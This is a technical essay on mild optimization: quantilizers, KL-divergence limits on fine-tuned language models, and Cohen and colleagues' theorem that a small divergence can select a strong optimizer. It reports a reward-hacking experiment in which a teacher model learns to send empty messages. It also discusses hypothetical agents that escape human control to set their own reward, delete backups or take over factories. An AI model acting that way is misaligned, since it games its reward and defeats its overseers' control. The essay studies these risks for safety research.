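One could instead try to keep the planner close to a trusted base distribution. A commenter on Taylor's 2015 post proposed a game in which a second system bets, at fixed odds, on whether an action came from the AI or from the base. At odds of 100 to 1, the bettor profits from any plan that the planner proposes more than 100 times as often as the base does, so the planner learns to avoid such plans. This could work well for plans that people make fairly often. For a plan with a base probability of one in a million, the bettor would have to estimate how rare it is among people, having seldom seen an example.

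With language models, a more direct correction is possible in principle, because a program can calculate the probability that the base model assigns to any text. The agent could discard the planner's proposals at rates that keep each text's probability at or below the permitted multiple of its probability under the base model. This would throw away much of what the search had found. The agent would also need to know how likely the planner was to produce each text, which is hard to calculate after a long search.

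### Where could a trusted base come from?

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A large part of the reason is that they lack a suitable base distribution. Recorded human behaviour is the most obvious candidate. Carey used 901 recordings of people driving a simulated car up a hill, 3,835 of the hopping robot and 380 games of video pinball. For each value of q, Carey trained a neural network to imitate only the recordings that scored in the top fraction q on the flawed reward.

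The results did not follow the theory closely. The theorem applies only to the pinball task, where the hidden part of the reward is purely a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Yet plain imitation did better than quantilizing on that task and one other. Quantilizing did best with the hopping robot, where the network trained on the top 1% clearly beat the imitator, while larger fractions brought little improvement.

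Carey notes that practice may depart from the theorem because the agent has only a sample of human behaviour and the network only approximates the quantilizer's distribution. Both problems are more serious when the stakes are higher. The top 1% of 380 games is fewer than four games, and a few thousand recordings can't establish that a disaster is rarer than one in a million. The network may also do things that no demonstrator did. Carey proves that an agent has no guarantee if it gives any probability to actions outside the base distribution, so a network that fills the gaps between recordings brings back, on a small scale, the problem of an untested planner.

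A learned model that predicts what a person would do could supply unlimited data. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that a very good predictor would be nearly certain of a single action, while the variety in a poor predictor's answers would reflect its errors. If the predictor gives one action a probability of 99.99%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses something else at most 1% of the time, however much better the alternatives score. To choose something else half the time, it would need q = 0.0002, which could make the predictor's strangest errors 5,000 times as likely.

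A reply to Dai conceded that there was no great answer, but suggested predicting what the person would do under slightly different circumstances, such as a different order of options, a different room temperature or a few different random words that the person had just thought of. This would capture plans that a person might easily have thought of but didn't. It could also lead to worse decisions, such as leaving a jacket at home because the simulated room was warmer than the real one. Still, it's the most promising of the suggestions for a human-based distribution, because the variety wouldn't come only from the model's mistakes.

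Another commenter in that discussion proposed doing without humans and weighting each action by how little impact it has. Impact would be measured by attainable utility, which tracks how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve various other goals. The commenter described such an agent as "mild on the inside of the algorithm" and hoped this could prevent trouble from optimizers that arise within it. The idea is attractive because it limits which options the agent starts from as well as how it chooses. But giving each harmful plan a low weight isn't enough if there are many of them. If each harmful plan has a thousandth of the weight of a harmless one, and there are a million harmful plans for every harmless one, the harmful plans make up 99.9% of the distribution.

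Marklund and colleagues start from a uniform distribution over the policies that perform best without any information about the goal. This is a sensible choice for a proof, since these policies achieve today's level of performance by definition, but an engineer would still have to find out which policies they are.

### Learning the base by quantilizing again

In 2018 Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, considered having the agent learn a safe base distribution from human feedback. Learning requires a search through distributions, and that search could exploit errors in the feedback just as a search through plans can exploit errors in the score. He therefore proposed to quantilize this search too, which requires another safe distribution at the next level up, and so on. The agent would learn one notion of a trustworthy way to solve problems and use it at every level. Demski called the idea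 very loose and doubted that people could give useful feedback even at slightly higher levels. A person can judge a plan, but judging a distribution over distributions of plans would require much better tools for inspecting AI systems.

In a follow-up, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the options are question-answering systems. Humans supply the first base distribution and scoring rule. In each later round, systems from the previous round supply a new base distribution and scoring rule, which are used to quantilize again. Humans also judge how a system reasons, so a system whose thinking looks bad can score poorly even if its answers are good.

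Demski then explains why quantilizers may be the wrong starting point. If the base distribution has a probability c of catastrophe, one round has a risk of at most c/q. Each further round weakens this bound, until it is useless. If each round multiplies the risk by the full 1/q, a risk of one in a million with q = 0.01 reaches 1 after three rounds. The total risk might stay low if each round became much better at recognizing catastrophes. For example, if the first round had a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each later round had half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 1 in 5,000. Demski did not know how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

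A deeper objection is that the bound c/q may be above 1 from the first round. To find a system that is both capable and well-meaning, the agent may need a tiny q. Equally coherent systems with different values may be much more common than the one it is looking for, which would make c larger than q. One proposed repair is to sample only small changes to a system that people already trust, so that the quantilizer only has to improve a good system instead of finding one. This repair relies mostly on the trusted system, and someone still has to define which changes count as small.

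### How much selection can a known error support?

Even with a trusted base, someone has to choose q. *Embedded Agency* compares it to a knob. Turning it seems to improve performance, but the risk rises until the system fails, possibly all at once. Gillen proposes choosing q based on how accurate the agent's scores are known to be. The simplest version, which Gillen credits to Taylor, assumes that scores are off by at most k on average across the base. The true value is then guaranteed to be at least the average score minus k/q.

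The car-painting example uses k = 0.01, which would be the right value if a factory takeover were really worth −9 and the other scores were correct.

| q | Average score | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | 0.944 | 0.924 |
| 0.3 | 0.973 | 0.940 |
| 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.880 |
| 0.01 | 0.991 | −0.009 |

The best guarantee comes at q = 0.3, where the agent nearly always sprays the car in a garage, with or without a second coat. A smaller q raises the score slightly but lowers the guarantee. If a planner first keeps the best of every ten drafts, the average score of its plans is 0.976, slightly higher than at q = 0.3. But the average error can now be ten times what it is across all drafts, so the guaranteed value falls to 0.876, and quantilizing those plans lowers it further.

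Gillen's own version uses a more detailed description of the agent's uncertainty. The agent works out which true goals are compatible with the known accuracy of its scores, then chooses the distribution over plans that does best under the worst of these goals. The result is often a quantilizer. In some of Gillen's toy examples, the distribution also excludes the highest-scoring plans because their scores are too uncertain. This seems better than using a fixed q, since the agent becomes more cautious where it knows less.

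An engineer can easily measure how accurate the scores are by testing them on examples held out of training, but those examples have to come from the same distribution as the plans the agent starts from. Scores that are accurate for human plans may be badly wrong for plans written by a strong planner, and a test on human plans would not reveal the error. Gillen also acknowledges that a limit on selection will be tempting to bypass. As a commenter put it, the extra damage from optimizing slightly more is never large, so developers may not notice that they have gone too far until it is too late.

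### Evidence from best-of-n sampling

Language models already offer a practical test of these ideas, because best-of-n sampling draws its candidates from a fixed model and so the worst-case factor of n applies. Best-of-100 has the same factor as a 0.01-quantilizer, 100, but scores slightly lower. Its answer is on average at the 99.0th percentile of the base distribution, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer.

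True quality often stops improving well before the factor gets that large. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which 25% of the preference labels used to train the scorer were wrong, which is about how often human raters disagree. Answers got worse once n exceeded 16. Some newer methods penalize straying from the base model or treat high scores as less reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reviews an earlier method of this kind that is provably optimal if the scorer's average squared error is small on answers drawn from the base model. This is the same as Gillen's condition, and it also doesn't cover answers from a separate planner.

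Whether harder selection helps or hurts depends largely on how extreme the scorer's errors can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers how true value changes as the top fraction kept by proxy score shrinks towards zero. Selection stays useful if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection becomes useless and then harmful. A quantilizer's bound covers even the worst of these cases, so it can be far too pessimistic for the others.

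Robot experiments show that the rate of safety violations can be far below the theorem's bound. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n selection in 60 simulated robot tasks. A fixed policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored them for progress and safety. Without selection, the robot broke a safety rule in 10.3% of its runs. The theorem's bound is 75 times that rate, which is far above 1 and so guarantees nothing. With selection, violations fell to 9.1%, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulator, violations fell to 4.5%.

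The averages hide serious failures. When the simulator had noisy information about where objects were, the robot's success rate at handing over a can of soda fell from 50% with 5 proposals to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues also counted how often actions that the simulator predicted were safe broke a rule. In one comparison, which used the same saved situations and rejected every action predicted to be unsafe, these mistakes rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75. The count could have risen at most fifteenfold, because the best of 75 proposals is also the best of fifteen winners from groups of five. It rose 1.7-fold, but no rule that relied on the simulator's predictions could have caught these actions.

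A softer final choice helped somewhat. Soft best-of-n, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also studies, favors higher-scoring candidates but doesn't always pick the top one. With 75 proposals and a simulated arm that responded too weakly, a moderate setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With noisy object positions, the best setting for safe completion raised it only from 44.5% to 45.8%. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of having a scorer. The robot's proposals came from the same fixed policy in all of these experiments, so the results show what a mild final choice can do when the planner does not adapt to the scorer's mistakes.

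## Can a small departure from a base model select a strongly optimizing agent?

A base model, which has learned only to predict text, can continue a document as a nurse, a novelist or a con artist because its training text contains the words of such people. Some of the agents it can simulate pursue their goals very hard. An AI that stays close to its base model could therefore still become a strong optimizer if the base model already gives such an agent a small probability of appearing.

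### What a limit on divergence allows

A quantilizer never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as its base does, so log₂(P(x)/B(x)) is at most log₂(1/q) for every option. KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the agent's choices, so it has the same upper bound. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of at most 3.32 bits, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 6.64 bits. The car-painting quantilizer had a divergence of only 2.16 bits because its cut fell partway through the garage row. With many small options instead of five, its divergence would be very close to 3.32 bits.

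But an agent can stay within 3.32 bits of its base and still be far more dangerous than a 0.1-quantilizer. Suppose a plan has a base probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The quantilizer chooses it at most one time in 100,000. An agent that chooses it with probability p, and otherwise follows the base, has a KL divergence from the base of about 20p − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At p = 0.2 this is 4 − 0.72, or about 3.3 bits. The agent can choose the one-in-a-million plan a fifth of the time because a divergence limit restricts only the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base's, not the ratio for each plan. Developers who train language models to earn a reward have commonly limited KL divergence, so their systems have the weaker protection.

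### Paying once for a whole conversation

Suppose the rare option is a simulated agent, and a base model has a probability of 2⁻²⁰ of continuing a text as a strong optimizer. An AI that always selects such a continuation, but otherwise follows the base model's probabilities, makes each of these texts 2²⁰ times as likely. Its divergence from the base model is 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, regardless of the text's length. Averaged over tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, this is about 0.014 nats per token for a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.00014 for one of 100,000.

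A chess game shows why the agent's departure from the base model nearly stops growing after enough strong moves. Suppose the base model is continuing the record of a game and assigns probability 2⁻²⁰ to one player being a grandmaster. On each turn, a grandmaster would certainly play one particular strong move, which an ordinary player would find one time in four. If the base model treated every player as ordinary, an agent that played forty such moves would depart from it by 80 bits. Because the base model allows for a grandmaster, the departure is only 20 bits. The first ten moves account for 19 of those bits, and by then the base model assigns probability 1/2 to the player being a grandmaster. The remaining thirty moves add only about 1 bit in total, because the base model now assigns strong moves a high probability.

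A per-token limit can therefore be much looser than it looks. A limit of 0.05 nats per token allows 50 nats over 1,000 tokens, or about 72 bits. That is enough to select a continuation that the base model would write about once in 2⁷² samples.

Prompting a language model also selects among its possible outputs. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey observed that a language model with a prompt resembles a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written that prompt. For a long prompt, q is tiny, so the quantilizer's guarantee is very weak. A weak guarantee alone doesn't make prompts dangerous, since people rarely choose them to produce a strong optimizer. A program that searched for the prompt with the highest-scoring results would be more worrying.

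### An optimizer that can send only n bits

The same accounting supports a harsher criticism of quantilizers. If short programs can specify strategies, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits, up to a constant number of extra bits.

To see why the quantilizer does at least as well, suppose the base distribution picks strategies by running random programs. It then runs any particular n-bit program with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, or 2^−(n+c) once a constant c allows for details of the programming language. If the optimizer is an n-bit program, the strategy it chooses has at least that probability under the base distribution. A quantilizer that samples only from the top 2^−(n+c) of the distribution must therefore draw this strategy or one that scores at least as high.

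The opposite direction uses a pseudo-random generator, a program that produces the same random-looking list every time it runs. Here the list consists of strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one entry in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so a list a few times 2ⁿ entries long almost certainly contains one. The optimizer can specify that entry with its position, which takes about n bits, and a fixed instruction to run the generator. With n = 20, for example, a 20-bit number can point to any of about a million entries. The specified strategy matches a typical draw from the quantilizer, but it could fall short of the quantilizer's average if that average depends on a few extraordinary strategies that a list of this length would probably miss.

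MIRI had already considered controlling a strong AI by restricting its outputs, and was not satisfied with the idea. If quantilizing amounts to the same restriction, it has the same weakness, because an AI needs little output or effort to hand the job to a search program.

The argument is convincing for a base distribution of random programs, but nobody would call that base safe. When people paint cars, they may obey a home-made search program so rarely that c is thousands of bits, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most 100, or less than seven bits. Even where c is small, a search program of 250 characters is about 2,000 bits long, so a quantilizer would need q to be about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ to be sure of selecting it. A language model is somewhere between these two bases. Its training text contains a lot of code and many descriptions of people running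 it, so it may need far fewer bits to produce a working program than choosing characters at random would.

### Imitators that can't rule out a change of behaviour

The probability of 2⁻²⁰ was only an assumption. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a sufficiently open-minded imitator must assign a strong optimizer some probability of this kind, even if everyone it learned from was harmless. They study reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward, under a limit on KL divergence from an imitator of trusted people.

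Such a limit measures the agent's divergence from the imitator, which can be zero even when its divergence from the people being imitated is infinite. Suppose a trusted engineer never deletes the backups, but the imitator gives deletion a 1% chance. The imitator is still an excellent predictor, since the engineer's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but deletes the backups one time in a hundred. Its divergence from the engineer is infinite because the engineer would never do this.

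The imitator in the theorem uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that treats every computer program as a hypothesis, in this case about how people choose their actions. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler hypotheses count for more. Each observed action then shifts weight towards the programs that predicted it. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

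Now consider an event that has never happened before and that a short program can recognize. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent whose next action will probably send an email to the White House. Every hypothesis about people has a twin that makes the same predictions until this event and afterwards predicts the actions of a nearly perfect reward maximizer. The twin's program is longer by at most Δ bits, where

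Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, U is the goal, and E is the event. The search for a good policy also needs a stopping point, which it computes from vξ, the target value v multiplied by the probability ξ that the model assigns to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

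Until the event happens, a hypothesis and its twin make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. When it happens, the twins still hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator must therefore give any sequence of the maximizer's actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the maximizer gives it. An agent that becomes the maximizer departs from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total, however long it runs afterwards.

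If Δ were 200 bits, an invented figure, the agent would need 139 nats, or an average of 0.0014 nats per token over 100,000 tokens. If the task were not urgent, the agent could copy the imitator, using none of its budget, until a suitable event occurred, and then use all of it.

In the printed theorem, the limit is Δ/log 2. With base-two logarithms, log 2 is 1, so the limit is Δ bits, as above. With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.44Δ nats (289 in the example), but the proof supports a limit of 0.69Δ nats (139 in the example). The theorem is still true in nats, but its limit is about twice as high as necessary.

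The proof shows that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward lies within this distance of the imitator, but it doesn't show whether that policy would do harm. Cohen and colleagues consider a setting where an agent can keep its reward near the maximum permanently only by unsafe means, such as escaping human control and setting the reward itself, and is clever enough to realize this. They think this setting is fairly plausible. If ordinary good work earns nearly the maximum reward, the theorem gives little cause for alarm.

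### Why more data helps so slowly

Δ does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only because more of the simple events will already have occurred in it, so recognizing the next unprecedented one takes a longer program. Cohen and colleagues ask readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of the past month with the simplest one in their second month of life. They also note that self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

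They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof only needs events of the form "time step T arrives". Each of these is unprecedented when it happens, and some very large values of T have very short descriptions, such as a 1 followed by a billion zeros.

No real agent could wait that long, but a shorter wait does not raise the penalty for switching much. After a trillion steps of data, an agent that runs for another billion steps will pass a multiple of a billion. Specifying which multiple takes about 10 bits, plus a few more to say that the count is in billions. With a thousand times as much data and the same agent lifetime, specifying the multiple would take about 20 bits, so the extra data would raise the penalty by only about 10 bits, or 7 nats.

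Changing the measure of distance does not obviously help. Total variation distance measures how much probability an agent moves from some actions to others. An agent that may move a tenth of its probability will move that entire tenth to the highest-scoring action, even if the base never takes that action. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even if the base is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A limit on KL divergence at least keeps the agent from doing anything the base never would.

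### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The base model wrote a student's side of a conversation, and the agent wrote the teacher's. Another program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. An episode ended after 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base model for the teacher, so an agent with a divergence budget of zero would have continued the conversation just as Mixtral would.

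They first used the usual fixed penalty on divergence at every token. The agent ignored a small penalty once it found a rewarding strategy, and it never learned much under a large one. So they designed a network that limited the total divergence in each episode. They trained four agents with a limit of 10 nats and three with a limit of 20, but discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it never learned to earn nearly as much reward as the others.

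The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to draw an empty reply from the student, which the rating program scored as neutral, at 0.5. This was probably the best strategy available, because every reply earned a rating and empty replies left room for more replies in the episode. For example, if an empty exchange took 10 tokens and a cheerful one took 40, an episode could hold 25 empty exchanges, scoring 12.5 in total, or six cheerful ones, scoring at most 6.

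With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Ten nats were too few for it to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but it still used nearly all of them to move towards silence.

Most of the divergence came in the first few messages, as in the chess game. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, though they should have become less frequent if a small divergence per token kept behaviour normal. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total divergence.

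A budget of 10 nats is enough to select one conversation in about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, this agent, like the one that deleted the backups, diverged more from real people than from the model of them.

They also had GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compare pairs of transcripts, and it usually preferred the less optimized teacher. The margins of error in these results are 2 to 5 percentage points.

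| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues say that Mixtral and the training process were too weak to test the theorem directly. In the theorem, the final behaviour is simple because a short program can define the goal and search for the best way to achieve it. Silence is simple in itself and happened to score well, so the experiment did not test that part of the argument. It showed that a small departure from the base model can produce a large and lasting change in behaviour. However, a silent teacher does not search or plan, so the experiment did not show that a small departure can produce a strong optimizer.

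### Would a penalty on summaries help?

A commenter on the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that a divergence penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. A model could still write long, beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to the conclusion that it should cheat to get its reward.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* wondered whether developers could apply the penalty at several scales, for example to a summary of the text as well as to its tokens. A summary stating that the teacher never spoke would look strange even if each empty message looked ordinary.

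But summarizing a text can never increase its KL divergence, so a summary of the silent teacher's conversation would be at most 10 or 20 nats from a summary of Mixtral's. If the extra penalty still compared summaries with Mixtral's, it would measure no more divergence than the total budget already limits. It could help if it compared them with summaries of real conversations, where silent teachers are presumably much rarer. The commenter made the related point that a penalty relative to the true human policy would automatically work at every scale.

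### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

An imitator that averages over its hypotheses can't give zero probability to an action that even one of them allows. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) introduces a more pessimistic imitator. It ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

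Suppose a pessimistic imitator keeps two equally weighted hypotheses about how someone paints cars. One assigns 60% to using a brush and 40% to using a spray. The other assigns 50% to a brush, 49% to a spray and 1% to taking over the paint factories. An imitator that averaged the hypotheses would take over the factories with probability 0.5%. The pessimistic imitator uses a brush 50% of the time and a spray 40% of the time, never attempts the takeover, and asks for help the other 10% of the time.

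If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses it keeps, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent's divergence from the person is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator to 10 nats also limits its divergence from the person to at most 10 nats. Under any finite limit, the agent cannot take an action that the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

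The guarantee rules out behavior that seems possible only because of the imitator's ignorance, but not behavior that people do show on rare occasions. If people would take over the factories one time in a million, an agent could still select a takeover by departing from the base model by about 20 bits.

The true description is very likely to stay among the hypotheses if α is much smaller than the description's starting weight. If that weight is one in a million, setting α to one in 100 million keeps the description there with a probability of at least 99%. But designers have to estimate the weight without knowing the true description, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general method for this. The true description must also be among the hypotheses to begin with, which they admit is often unrealistic.

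The imitator asks for help less and less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all time steps, has a finite expected value. But with the numbers above and only two possible actions, their upper bound on that value is about 5 × 10³¹, so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than anyone could wait.

It did far better in a small simulation. The imitator learned to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. With about half a million hypotheses and 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average over 20 runs, and no client left.

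Nobody knows how to build a practical version for a language model. An ensemble of models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

The approach would also limit what the agent can achieve. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that it works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. People can recognize a won chess game, a safe arrival or a cure for malaria even if it required steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this, and hope for "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe rather than the best possible performance.

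### Later attempts to build in caution

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that works with existing models, as long as a program can draw outputs from them and calculate the probability of any given output. A designer chooses a number s of models to rely on, without having to know which are safe. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give this output, divided by the average over all the models. After R failed attempts, it gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

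For example, suppose that one of three models gives a harmful program a probability of 0.5, while the other two give it one in a million. With s = 2, each time the program is sampled, the algorithm accepts it with a probability of about six in a million. The probability that the algorithm outputs the program within ten attempts is at most one in 100,000.

Even harmless language models may rarely agree closely enough for the algorithm to give an answer. If their overlap is 1%, it gives no answer about 90% of the time after ten attempts. Kalai and colleagues also note that the method offers less protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), because the same jailbreaks often work on many models. The theorem's hypotheses may pose a similar problem, because every open-minded imitator gives some weight to the same simple changes of behaviour.

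Another approach is to train the scorer to be cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a pessimistic scorer produced better results without a KL limit than with one, while an ordinary scorer did much better with the limit. Distance from the base model matters less if the scorer does not overrate unfamiliar answers.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use the theorem's reasoning to help the designer. An open-minded agent can't rule out that a simple unprecedented event will be followed by disaster. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for rewards as low as −L. After an event that takes K bits to describe, the model assigns a probability of roughly 2^−K to receiving −L forever. The agent's expected value is then at most about 1 − (L + 1) · 2^−K. If its expected value falls to −1 or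 below, a trusted mentor (a person or another AI) takes over.

Ignoring a constant factor, an event of 20 bits triggers this if L is about 2 million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the optimizing part of the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor has caused it. The agent needs no limit on KL divergence and can maximize its reward without restraint in familiar situations. It also learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor, while handing over control less and less often.

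The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it also avoids any simply described achievement that its mentors could not produce. Raising L makes it more cautious about both kinds of novelty. Like Solomonoff induction, the agent is not computable. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

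### Can a base model simulate a strong optimizer at all?

The theorem's imitator can reproduce any strategy that a program can carry out, including an exhaustive search through plans. A real base model is limited by its training and by the computation it does for each token, so it can simulate only some optimizers. If it can play chess only as well as a good amateur, selecting a text about a grandmaster produces moves that a good amateur would expect from a grandmaster. Getting real grandmaster moves would take more bits of departure from the base model throughout the game, not just the bits needed to select the text.

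*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes models that learn from records of people playing video games such as Breakout. If a user asks such a model for a high score, it tries to play like a person who gets one. That play is better than typical human play, but it is still an imitation of a person.

This is a good objection to reading the theorem as a description of present language models, and it explains why 20 bits might select only a mediocre optimizer. It is less reassuring about future models. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that selecting harder from a generative model means sampling from more capable agents as well as less likely actions, which makes a deceptive agent more likely. It also argues that quantilizing adds so few bits of optimization for the resources it uses that developers would do better to train a bigger model for longer. But a bigger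 model can simulate more capable agents, so the same 20 bits could select a stronger optimizer.

A simulated agent may also use more computation than the base model uses for one token, by reasoning in writing over thousands of tokens or by using a computer if it has access to one. A base model that plays chess badly can still simulate someone who starts a chess program and copies its moves. The size of the departure from the base model, in bits, then depends on how likely the base model is to type the command that starts the program. In settings where people routinely run such programs, it could be well below 20 bits.

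## How far does behaviour move when language models are changed only a little?

A small change to a language model could make it more dangerous by improving its ability to find ways to reach a goal, or by altering its character so that it acts on motives its developers never chose. Researchers tested both possibilities in 2025 and 2026, mostly in separate experiments, and they measured the size of the change in different ways. Some used KL divergence, while others counted the tokens that differed or the parameters (a network's adjustable numbers) that training altered. A change that is tiny by one measure can be large by another.

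### Selecting answers the base model could already give

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training creates new abilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In maths experiments, they compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained this way, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded.

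The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 school-level problems that it solved least reliably, and found sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them, so lucky guesses were not the main reason. A direct test also showed that the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions, but it covered only two problems.

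These results allow a rough estimate in bits. Always solving a problem, like always selecting a simulated agent, requires departing from the base model by at least log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the base model's chance of success on one attempt. The minimum is 7 bits for a problem that the base model solves once in 128 attempts, and 10 bits for one that it solves once in 1,024. Both are less than the 10 nats (14.4 bits) that Cohen and colleagues allowed their silent teacher.

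Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that under idealized conditions reinforcement learning converges to the solution of a new task that departs least from the original model. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry and tool use, without penalizing divergence from the original model. For the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning changed the model less than supervised training on example answers did, and preserved its older skills better. This seems to be because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which it was already likely to produce. Training the model to copy only its own correct answers kept it about as close to the original.

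Shenfeld and colleagues mainly measured KL divergence in the opposite direction from a quantilizer's, averaging over the original model's outputs instead of the new model's. This direction predicted forgetting best, but it barely increases when a rare plan becomes common. If the original model chooses a plan one time in a million and the new model chooses it a fifth of the time, the divergence is about 3.3 bits in the quantilizer's direction and only 0.32 bits in theirs. The successful policy closest to the original model may also be unsafe, since the answers that earn the reward may be harmful.

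If training mostly selects among answers the base model can already produce, a different way of sampling from that model might have the same effect. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled, so that an answer twice as likely as another became sixteen times as likely. Their program approximated this by repeatedly rewriting the end of a draft and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its probability under the base model, without checking whether the answer was correct.

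On 500 maths problems, Karan and Du's sampling method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for reinforcement learning. It required nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Favouring likelier tokens one at a time, which needs much less computation, reached 69.0%. On programming problems, Karan and Du's method scored 57.3% and the reinforcement-learning model 53.7%, though that model had been trained only on maths.

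*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect with other models. On the same 500 problems, the sampling method recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME, a harder American school competition, it brought no consistent gain. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems with this method and 20.0% with ordinary sampling. Making likely answers likelier therefore accounts for part of what training does, but on hard problems training also seems to pick out good answers to which the base model gives low probability.

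### A few tokens, or thirteen parameters

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, examines where training changes a model's choices. In one comparison on AIME problems, a trained model with 32 billion parameters made almost the same predictions as its base model at more than 98% of tokens. The researchers then had the base model write solutions but substituted the trained model's token where the two diverged strongly. Changing about 38 tokens per solution raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the trained model's level. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions removed the gain. A more strongly trained model reached 44%, and matching it took about 280 changed tokens.

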